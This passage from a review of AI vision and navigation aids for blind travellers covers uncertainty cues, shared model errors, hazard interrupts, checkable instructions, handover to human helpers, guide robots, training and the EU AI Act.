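The drop in rated reliability is harder to interpret. All nine pictures were hard, so the lower ratings may have been more accurate. But without easy pictures, the study can't show whether trust would have stayed high when the models were right. If, for example, a clear photograph of a soup tin scored 5.8 with the merged version and a blurred one scored 3.9, that would be good evidence of better calibration. If both scored 3.9, the merged version would only have lowered trust, and people might stop using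 descriptions that were good enough to rely on.

In one sign of this risk, a participant flagged a correct figure for Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. The models had described different parts of a crowded map, which a listener can easily mistake for disagreement.

When the models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round, another participant pointed out that he could settle this by holding it, and that he would then be biased against the model that was wrong. Checking a detail by touch, such as shape, may therefore help a user decide which model to believe about the dose. This is only weak evidence, because a model that recognizes shapes well can still be bad at reading small print.

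### When two models make the same mistake

One participant in Chen's study felt secure about anything that all the models agreed on. How far that is justified depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, each is wrong 10% of the time, and whenever both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

| | Errors independent | Half of one model's errors shared by the other |
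|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10 | 50 |
| Disagree | 180 | 100 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 10/820 = 1.2% | 50/900 = 5.6% |

More generally, if each model has an error rate *e* and the second model shares a fraction *s* of the first one's errors:

P(wrong | agree) = *es* / (1 − 2*e* + 2*es*)

If the models share all their errors, this is simply *e*, and the second model adds nothing.

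Users may prefer the models with more shared errors, which seem more dependable because they disagree on only 100 questions instead of 180. But when these models agree, their answer is more than four times as likely to be wrong. When the models disagree, each is right half the time in both cases, so a disagreement is a reason to check but doesn't show which answer to choose.

In the earlier kerb example, where stepping out in front of a car counts as a loss of 1,000, these rates would give an expected loss of about 12 if the two models' errors were independent and 56 if they were shared. Crossing by ear had an expected loss of 8, so even when two independent models agreed, following them would not be justified. For a shop door, where the loss was 5, either pair would be good enough.

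The assumption that two wrong models give the same answer holds at the kerb if the only possible answers are "clear" and "not clear". But two models can misread a bus number in different ways. If independent misreadings matched only one time in five, an agreed bus number would be wrong about 0.25% of the time instead of 1.2%. Agreement is therefore better evidence for a bus number than for a claim that the road is clear.

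Developers can reduce shared errors by using models from different companies, as Chen's team did, but models given the same photograph will still share its glare, blur and missing edges. Asking one model three times helps less because it may repeat its mistake, as Claude did with the chairs. A claim that appears in nine descriptions from three models may therefore have only three partly independent sources. Chen's prototype could show this by giving a separate count for each model, such as three of three for GPT and two of three for Gemini.

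### What each signal needs and costs the listener

| Signal | What it needs from the software | What it costs the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Worded doubt | Doubt that appears more often on wrong answers | About a second, and some guesswork about its meaning |
| Percentage | Confidence that matches accuracy on her own kind of pictures | One to three seconds, and the effort of using a number |
| Agreement count | Several models with different weaknesses | Longer replies and a longer wait |
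| Abstention | Confidence that is lower for wrong answers | Little listening time, but the loss of some right answers |

Expressing doubt well in words is hard. Kim and colleagues cite research in which language models already expressed confidence and doubt in their replies, but at the wrong times. MacLeod's team cite an experiment in which people overestimated the likelihood of rare events when the description used words instead of numbers.

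The choice between words and numbers may also depend on the user. MacLeod's team found no significant difference between them. In Chen's study, five of the 15 participants preferred a count of which models supported a claim, four preferred a percentage, four preferred no indicator at all, and only two preferred words such as "moderately supported". Several found the words ambiguous, and one thought a screen reader handled percentages better. An app could reasonably let users choose.

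Agreement counts work with commercial models whose internal probabilities outsiders cannot read, but they make replies much longer. At the earlier rate of ten words in three seconds, "there are two white chairs on the left" takes about two and a half seconds. Naming three models and giving a count for each would add 12 words and nearly four seconds. "All three agree" takes about one second but omits how often each model repeated the claim.

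Even a short count would arrive late on a street, because the app has to wait for the slowest model and then compare the answers. Chen's team expected live video to be difficult because reading out the differences takes time that is already short. They suggested a higher pitch, a softer voice or a questioning tone for doubtful claims. These would take no extra time, but traffic noise could drown out a softer voice. One participant disliked the idea of using any sounds because she had struggled with the tone that Seeing AI uses to indicate darkness.

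Abstention spares users most of the listening but takes a decision away from them. MacLeod's six participants disagreed about this. One wanted less information if it was more reliable, because she did not want to share the wrong picture. Another, who had just learned how wrong the captions could be, still wanted more information so that he could decide for himself whether to trust it. Selective prediction, described earlier, gives an answer only above a confidence threshold. It could suit both participants if users could set the threshold. "Don't know" was also useful in the grocery study, because people responded by taking another picture.

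The threshold should also depend on the task. *More Than Just Access* (2026) recommends that AI tools offer a more cautious mode for medical, financial and navigation questions, so that people do not carry over trust gained in low-stakes use. It also recommends that tools announce when a request has failed or is still running, which might have helped the participants who waited in silence for ChatGPT to mention a sign. The study did not test these recommendations in an experiment. A cautious mode would have to switch on by itself at a kerb, since a traveller in a hurry might forget to turn it on.

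Word order also matters. A hedge at the start of a description warns the listener before she acts on it, but "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a step" takes about four seconds to say and puts "step" last. For a hazard, "possible step ahead" is quicker and clearer. For a road, MacLeod's results suggest that "one chance in ten that a car is coming" might prompt more caution than "90% clear". The participants in that study were reading tweets, though, and an app could decline to answer if the risk was that high.

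### Hazards that the description leaves out

None of these signals can flag something that the software leaves out, like the scooter in the earlier example. Kim, Oskiper and colleagues found the same limit in a different task. Ten blind and low-vision people asked about 3D computer models, rebuilt them in clay and proposed a change to each design. Sighted researchers played an AI assistant and answered from prepared scripts. The answers gave participants a general idea of the shape but not enough to specify a change, because they also needed to know about features they had not thought to ask about, and a confidence score on each answer would not have helped with that.

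Comparing several models could help with omissions, because one model's description may include the scooter when the others leave it out. But Chen's participants were often suspicious of details that appeared in only one or two descriptions, and a percentage would make such a detail look even weaker. If one of nine descriptions included the scooter, the app would report 11% support for it.

An aid for travellers should probably report a hazard, unlike the colour of a chair, even when only one model's output includes it. This would produce more false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley's work suggests that people may switch off an aid that raises too many. But a false alarm about a scooter on the pavement does little harm, because the traveller can check with a sweep of her cane.

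## Designs that add a non-visual check or limit what the language model decides

A language model that signals uncertainty still determines what the traveller hears about a hazard. Developers can instead limit what the model decides, or have it give directions that the traveller can check with a cane or by ear. Trials of these designs mostly measured speed, success and collisions. They did not include deliberate errors to test whether users would notice, so they are better evidence that the designs are useful than that they protect against over-reliance.

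### Leaving obstacles to the cane and the sensors

Zandi and colleagues note that a simple range sensor can detect something 80 centimetres ahead but cannot identify it. Vision-language models can read the sign on a pole, although they often misjudge where the pole is. Developers can therefore design aids so that travellers rely on a cane, dog or sensors for the next few steps, and on the language model for signs, names and descriptions. If the model then mistakes a bank for a pharmacy, the error sends the traveller into the wrong building but not into a post.

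Mobilio, a phone app from Harvard, guides blind and low-vision people without using a language model. Users wear the phone on their chest, listen through open-ear headphones and use their white cane as usual. A vision model finds the walkable surfaces in the camera's view. The app combines this information with satellite positioning, motion sensors and, on phones that have one, a laser range sensor. It then steers users with beeps from their left or right. Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision* says the team trained the model on pictures taken from a pedestrian's viewpoint because models trained on pictures from cars often misclassify pavements and crossings. The app also measures how accurately each person follows the beeps and adjusts the beeps to suit that person.

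Mobilio's developers, Raymond Liu and Patrick Slade, tested it with nine blind people and five with a visual impairment. Each participant walked an outdoor path and an indoor obstacle course with Mobilio and a cane, and also with Google Maps and a cane. According to Nature Asia's *AI smartphone app helps people with blindness navigate outdoors* (2026), participants using Mobilio completed the path 13% faster on average and needed about 72% fewer verbal corrections. On the obstacle course they touched obstacles 41% less often but took about 17% longer. Harvard's announcement includes the faster time on the path and the fewer obstacle contacts but leaves out the slower time on the course.

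Google Maps was a realistic alternative on the outdoor path, but it does not detect obstacles, so the indoor course in effect compared Mobilio with the cane alone. *Efficacy of electronic travel aids for the blind and visually impaired* (Pittet, Villar Ortega and colleagues, 2026) directly compared electronic aids with the cane alone. Thirteen people walked an indoor course with only a cane, with a cane and NOA, and with a cane and BuzzClip. NOA is a shoulder-worn device with three cameras that signals obstacles with directional sounds, and BuzzClip is an ultrasonic sensor that clips to the cane and vibrates.

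| Average per person | Cane alone | Cane and NOA | Cane and BuzzClip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, as a share of preferred walking speed | 68% | 60% | 57% |
| Times the cane touched an obstacle | 4.7 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Times the body touched an obstacle | 2.9 | 1.6 | 3.5 |

The last row, body contacts, matters most for safety, because a cane is meant to touch obstacles. NOA reduced body contacts by about 45%, and BuzzClip did not reduce them. Twelve of the 13 participants preferred NOA, although some reported that its alerts came too late or not at all. The researchers' listed affiliations include Biped Robotics, which makes NOA.

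Participants walked more slowly with NOA, as they did on Mobilio's obstacle course. Walking slowly gives people more time to find things with a cane, so it may account for part of the reduction in contacts. Researchers could test this by having people repeat the course at the slower pace with only a cane. The delay may shrink with practice. Users of a wearable system described in Physics World became faster with training, until they were about as fast as with a cane. In *Comparison of the Effectiveness of Smart Vision Glasses*, blind students were faster and made fewer mistakes with glasses and a cane than with a cane alone.

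A language model may not be the best tool even for finding things. In a second task, Pittet's team asked participants to find a person in a room using NOA. Participants succeeded in 62% of trials with a generative AI version, which gave natural descriptions, and in 79% with a deep-learning version, which gave short spatial directions. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If it is real, a developer might use the language model to understand the request and a detector to give the directions.

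Bus stops suit this approach because they don't move and have a pole that the traveller can touch. *Field evaluation of a mobile app* (2023) tested All_Aboard, an app that recognises bus-stop signs through the camera and uses sound to indicate their distance. Blind and visually impaired people used it to look for ten stops in central Boston and ten in a suburb. It succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 52% for Google Maps. Satellite positioning can leave a traveller several metres from a stop, where a driver may pass her without stopping.

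In many places, the realistic alternative to a navigation app is asking someone for directions. NYU Langone Health, which helped develop the navigation app UNav, reports a study of 20 blind or low-vision people. They took fewer wrong turns and had fewer cane contacts with the app than with directions given in person. Refusing such an app in an unfamiliar hospital and relying on a receptionist's directions could therefore be under-reliance.

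If the language model never mentions hazards, this division of work may leave the traveller without warning of some that the model could have identified. A range sensor registers wet concrete as flat, and a cane finds it only by going into it, but a model could read the warning sign beside it. A better rule lets the model add hazards to those the cane and sensors have found, but not cancel any. The traveller also has to maintain her existing cane technique, which *Technology for blindness and low vision*, a guide for rehabilitation clinicians, warns users of such devices not to abandon.

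### Instructions that a cane or an ear can confirm

A navigation aid might give an ordinary instruction such as, "Go straight for fifteen metres. The pharmacy is on your left." A blind traveller who follows it to the wrong door cannot tell that it is the wrong one until she is inside.

A version she can check would be "Follow the shopfronts on your left with your cane. Pass one recessed doorway. The next gap is the pharmacy, with a metal ramp and a sliding door you can hear. If you reach a kerb, you have gone too far." She can follow the shopfronts, count the doorway, confirm the entrance by its ramp and door, and tell from the kerb if she has missed it.

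The features have to be distinctive. Suppose the phone leads her to the right door 90% of the time. The right door has a ramp where the phone describes one in 95% of cases, and a wrong door has one in 20%. If she finds a ramp, the chance that she is at the right door rises:

0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 97.7%

If she does not find one, the chance falls to 36%, and she should ask someone before going in. If the phone had described only "a door with a handle", finding the handle would barely have changed the chance, because nearly every door has one. The NaviNote participant who stopped at a similar object had the same problem.

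The model could also report a ramp that isn't there, and the traveller would then doubt that she was at the right door when she was. She would lose a little time but would not be in danger. Developers can reduce such mistakes by storing features that someone has confirmed on site. A stored record of a ramp is also stronger evidence than the model's report from the current picture, because a single misreading of the picture could produce both the wrong door and the wrong description of it.

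Checkable instructions take longer to speak. At ten words every three seconds, the first version takes about three seconds and the second takes 12. The app can give the second version one step at a time, and the traveller can ask for the next step when she finds the doorway with her cane. This also gives her less to remember, but she needs a free hand or a voice command to ask.

If Fok and Weld are right about verifiable explanations, such instructions should reduce over-reliance, but nobody appears to have tested this. The instructions would work badly in a large open square, where there may be nothing for a cane to follow. At a kerb, the app could describe where the crossing starts and which way it runs, and a traveller could check this against a tactile strip or the sound of parallel traffic. But the app could not give her a way to confirm that no car is coming.

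### Letting hazard warnings interrupt

A hazard interrupt cuts off whatever the phone is saying to give a short warning, such as "stop" or a distinctive sound. Without one, a warning about a step can come three seconds late because the phone is still reading out a ten-word sentence. The traveller may have walked more than two metres by then, which is farther than her cane reaches.

Interruptions are useful only if they are selective. *ForeSightGuide* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that selects the important objects before a language model describes them. Software detects objects in the camera's view, estimates their distance and places them on an overhead map. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking movement, predicts where each moving object will go. The system keeps stationary objects that are close enough to be hazardous and moving objects that are heading towards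 the user or will come near her, and masks the rest out of the picture. The language model then receives the masked picture and a list of the remaining objects with their predicted movement.

Wang's team compared it with two general models on 107 moments from indoor and outdoor scenes with moving hazards. They counted alerts that the user did not need and important obstacles that the system failed to mention.

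| | Redundant alerts (per output) | Missed obstacles (per output) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 186 (1.74) | 6 (0.056) |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 190 (1.78) | 42 (0.392) |
| ForeSightGuide | 32 (0.299) | 12 (0.112) |

ForeSightGuide missed 12 obstacles across 107 outputs, or 0.112 per output. The 0.112 figure is not the share of obstacles missed, because one output could involve several obstacles or none.

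ForeSightGuide gave 154 fewer redundant alerts than GPT-5.5 but missed 12 obstacles to GPT-5.5's six, so it avoided about 26 redundant alerts for each extra miss. On these figures, GPT-5.5 is the better choice if missing an obstacle does more than about 26 times as much harm as a redundant alert. That would easily be true of a car, but not of a bollard that the cane finds a second later. The difference in misses could also be due to chance.

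Redundant alerts are a bigger problem when they come close together. ForeSightGuide's language model produces an output every three seconds. If GPT-5.5 ran at the same rate and each redundant alert had five words, these alerts would fill about 2.6 of every three seconds, compared with less than half a second for ForeSightGuide's. A traveller using GPT-5.5 would probably turn the aid off and then get no warnings from it.

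Misses and false alarms do not always trade off against each other. ForeSightGuide did better than Qwen3-VL on both, even though it uses an older language model, Qwen2-VL. The researchers had trained Qwen2-VL further on walking scenes, so the filter may not be the only reason for the improvement. Prompting GPT-5.5 to report only urgent hazards might also have narrowed its gap with ForeSightGuide.

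Filtering creates its own danger, because the language model cannot warn the user about anything masked out of the image it receives. A cyclist who is heading away and then swerves back could be missing from the image when the user needs the warning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction method is too simple for the way people move in crowds.

When the user must react urgently, the system pulls them in a safe direction with a motorised device instead of relying on speech. A path planner, which is faster than the language model, controls the device between the model's outputs. In a live walking test, the planner responded every 650 milliseconds on average and was right in 71% of 753 cases. The language model's instructions were right in 84% of 186 cases. ChatGPT judged whether each was right, and Wang's team do not report how many people walked or whether any were blind. If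 the figures are accurate, the part of the system meant for emergencies was less reliable than the language model. A pull in the wrong direction may also be harder to resist than a wrong spoken instruction.

Reliable warnings could increase omission errors. Someone whose phone has warned her about ten steps in a row may start to assume that silence means there is no step, when it can also mean that the app has crashed or the lens is covered. A faint tick every few seconds could show that the warnings are working, but it would be one more sound to listen to and would not show that the path is clear.

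### Refusing, or handing over to a person

An app can also decline certain questions. It should choose which ones based on the task as well as the model's confidence, which can be high even when the model has missed a hazard. For example, the app could refuse to judge whether it is safe to cross a street and offer to call a sighted helper.

In the earlier calculation, following a phone that is right 98% of the time across a road has an expected loss of 20, and crossing by ear has an expected loss of 8. Suppose a human helper on a video call is wrong 1% of the time, and connecting the call costs 5 in time and effort. The expected loss is then:

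0.01 × 1,000 + 5 = 15

The helper judges traffic better than the phone does, but less well than the traveller can by ear. The helper sees the road through the same narrow camera and with a delay, so even a careful helper may miss a car. Handing the decision to the helper would be the wrong choice here, unless the traveller were somewhere like a busy roundabout, where crossing by ear is much more dangerous.

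Reading a medicine dose is different because touch and hearing don't help. Suppose a wrong dose also counts as a loss of 1,000, the model misreads one label in 20, and a human reader misreads one in 200. The expected loss is then 50 for trusting the model and 10 for calling the person. Both sets of figures are invented, but they suggest that handover suits reading important text better than crossing roads. Some blind users already call a volunteer about money or documents.

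If the app refuses to answer "Is it safe to cross?", the traveller can easily get around the refusal by asking what it sees, and "an empty road with a shop opposite" will sound like permission to cross. To prevent this, the app would have to recognise that she is at a kerb, whatever she asks. It could then describe the shop and add that the picture cannot show whether a car is coming.

Calling a person also means waiting, finding a signal and giving up some privacy. A traveller may not want a stranger to see her bank letter or prescription. If an app refers too many questions to a person, she may choose a less cautious app, so it should keep answering questions where a mistake does little harm.

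### Sharing control with a guide robot

The museum robot in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* limits its language model more strictly, giving it no part in steering. The robot looks like a suitcase, and the user holds its handle while it steers around obstacles with laser sensors and cameras. When the robot stops, GPT-4o uses a picture to explain why in one sentence, for example that about three people are standing ahead, facing away. The user can also press a button to hear a description of the surroundings.

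A wrong explanation is less dangerous here because the robot has already stopped. If GPT-4o mistakes a barrier for a crowd, the user asks people to move, gets no reply and reaches out to touch the barrier. But GPT-4o's instructions forbid phrases such as "I do not know". When the robot classifies a blockage as an "unknown obstacle", the model must therefore name an object that the robot's detector could not identify. Letting the model report an unidentified obstacle would be safer.

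The user decides how to deal with the blockage. She can press one button to make the robot ask people to move, or another to make it ask for help. She can also speak to people herself or push the obstacle aside. Over three weeks, the six blind participants increasingly let the robot speak for them in noisy or crowded places, but continued to deal with blockages themselves in quieter ones. They also began to ask for descriptions because they needed particular information rather than because they were curious. This suggests that people can learn when a machine's help is useful.

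A guide robot can carry more sensors than a phone, but it is expensive and awkward to transport. People who would recognise a white cane or guide dog may also not realise that the robot's user is blind, so they may not know to make room for her.

Guide dogs are trained to disobey unsafe commands, a safeguard called intelligent disobedience that none of these trials tested. If the handler tells the dog to go forward when a car is coming, a well-trained dog stays where it is. The handler decides when to cross, and the dog can only refuse. A phone that answers "the road is clear" reverses these roles, because it tells the traveller it is safe to go and leaves them to find any reason not to.

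Developers could copy the dog by letting an aid warn of cars but never announce a clear road. Crossing by ear has an expected loss of 8 in the earlier example, of which 5 comes from the one crossing in 200 where she misjudges the traffic. Suppose the aid catches 80% of those mistakes. Leaving out the cost of needless waits, the expected loss falls to:

0.2 × 5 + 3 = 4

This benefit depends on her listening as carefully as before. If she relaxes and makes five times as many mistakes, the loss returns to 8, the same as without the aid. The aid makes her less safe only if she becomes even more careless, but this wide margin holds only while the aid still catches 80% of her mistakes. A camera might catch that many with slow electric cars, which are quiet but easy to see. It would not help with a car that is still behind a bend.

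A robot could stop and explain why whenever its sensors show that a command is unsafe, whether the command came from the user or a language model. It is harder to decide when the user may overrule the robot, since one that refuses to pass a harmless puddle could leave her stranded. She could be allowed to overrule it after checking the ground with a cane, but not when its sensors have detected a moving car.

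### How much a traveller can listen to

Most of these designs add sound, which can make a quiet car harder to hear even when the user wears open-ear headphones. Zandi and colleagues report that too much information from electronic aids can measurably impair navigation. They argue that canes and guide dogs have lasted partly because they leave the ears free.

A navigation app can give fewer instructions without guiding people less well. Mascetti, Ahmetovic and colleagues (2025), in *NavGraph*, compared two versions of an app with ten blind participants. Both versions located the user in the same way and used the same kinds of speech and sound, but NavGraph chose routes and instructions differently. Where possible, it directed people towards an area instead of an exact point, so it did not have to correct every small deviation. With NavGraph, participants received significantly fewer instructions,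 found them clearer, spent more time in places where it was safe to walk, and took no longer to arrive.

This is good evidence that an aid can be safer without talking more. But the system already had a map of the safe areas. A language model used on an unfamiliar street has no such map, so it can't identify as easily which corrections it can leave out.

The timing of instructions matters as much as the number of words. *Enhanced Accessibility for Mobile Indoor Navigation* (2026) cites research on overshot turns, which found that response time depends on walking speed and individual style. A fixed delay that suits one person will make another turn too late. An app that measures how its user responds, as Mobilio does, could adjust the timing for that person.

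Beeps and vibrations are quicker than sentences but carry less information, and people have to learn them. Four of Pittet's 13 participants had trouble understanding NOA's obstacle sounds, particularly their direction. Six found BuzzClip's vibrations too weak, and some could not easily tell them from the cane's natural vibration. The studies reviewed in *Enhanced Accessibility for Mobile Indoor Navigation* tended towards speech, but none of the three options (speech, other sounds or vibration) was clearly superior.

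*InSight* (2026), a phone assistant that describes the scene and gives route guidance while the user walks, lets them control how much it speaks by setting the interval between announcements. They might choose frequent descriptions in a quiet park and long gaps on a busy road. But a long gap can delay a warning, so the setting should apply to descriptions and not to warnings about urgent hazards.

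### Products, training and the law

A review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*, summarised in *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization* (2026), found that major commercial systems lack cues to the reliability of each answer and hazard interrupts that put safety first. The review proposes a framework that divides work between person and device according to the task.

Companies have a reason not to interrupt users with hazard warnings. An app that warns about some steps encourages people to navigate with it, which makers of general assistants tell them not to do. If the warnings were only as accurate as ForeSightGuide's fast responses, adding them could do more harm than good. Companies have less excuse for omitting reliability cues when their apps read medicine labels and expiry dates, because the user is standing still and has time to listen.

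The makers of Guided Vision, Be My AI and ChatGPT's live video give broad warnings against using them for navigation. According to OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, Be My Eyes also told users more specifically not to rely on Be My AI for crossing the street, reading prescriptions or checking ingredients for allergens.

The error rates justify such warnings, but a traveller who reads one when she installs an app may not remember it at a kerb months later. In Skitka's simulator, even the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference. A warning is more likely to help if it gives the user something to do. When she asks about traffic, the app could say that it cannot judge the road, then stay silent so that she can listen.

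Training in AI aids has so far been largely informal. Cappellani (2026), in *AI-driven, low-cost aids for people with visual impairment*, observes that patients increasingly adopt these tools by themselves, and that practical guidance from other users online often outpaces published research. Other users know a lot about which app reads a menu well, but they are less reliable on rare and dangerous errors, because someone who has crossed 50 roads on a phone's advice without harm may recommend it in good faith.

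Orientation and mobility instructors could add a simple test in which the student has the phone read 20 signs that the instructor has chosen on a familiar street. If the phone gets two wrong, the measured error rate is 10%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. That result is enough to show that the student should confirm important signs, but the estimate is far too imprecise to justify trusting the phone with traffic. The student should repeat the test after a major update.

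The instructor could also watch how the student uses her cane while the phone is talking. If she narrows her sweep or stops sweeping, she loses protection against obstacles that the phone may not report, and the instructor can correct this immediately.

There is not yet good evidence about how much training achieves. *Audio-motor and related audio-spatial interventions for spatial function* (2026) reviewed ten studies (151 participants in total) of training and devices that use sound to teach or support spatial skills. Some people improved at locating sounds or navigating, but the certainty of the evidence was low or very low for every outcome. Instructors therefore have little research on how many lessons with a beeping aid are enough, or how long the benefit lasts.

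Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses. The Article probably does not cover most apps that blind travellers use, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes areas such as hiring, policing and border control, but not describing a street to a pedestrian. A specialised aid could qualify if it were a medical device that an outside body had to assess before sale, since EU law counts some products that compensate for a disability as medical devices. A general assistant such as Gemini is unlikely to qualify this way. Article 14 is also written for systems that an organisation has assigned someone to oversee, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A blind woman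 crossing a road with her own phone has no such overseer, so any protection would have to come from the aid's design.
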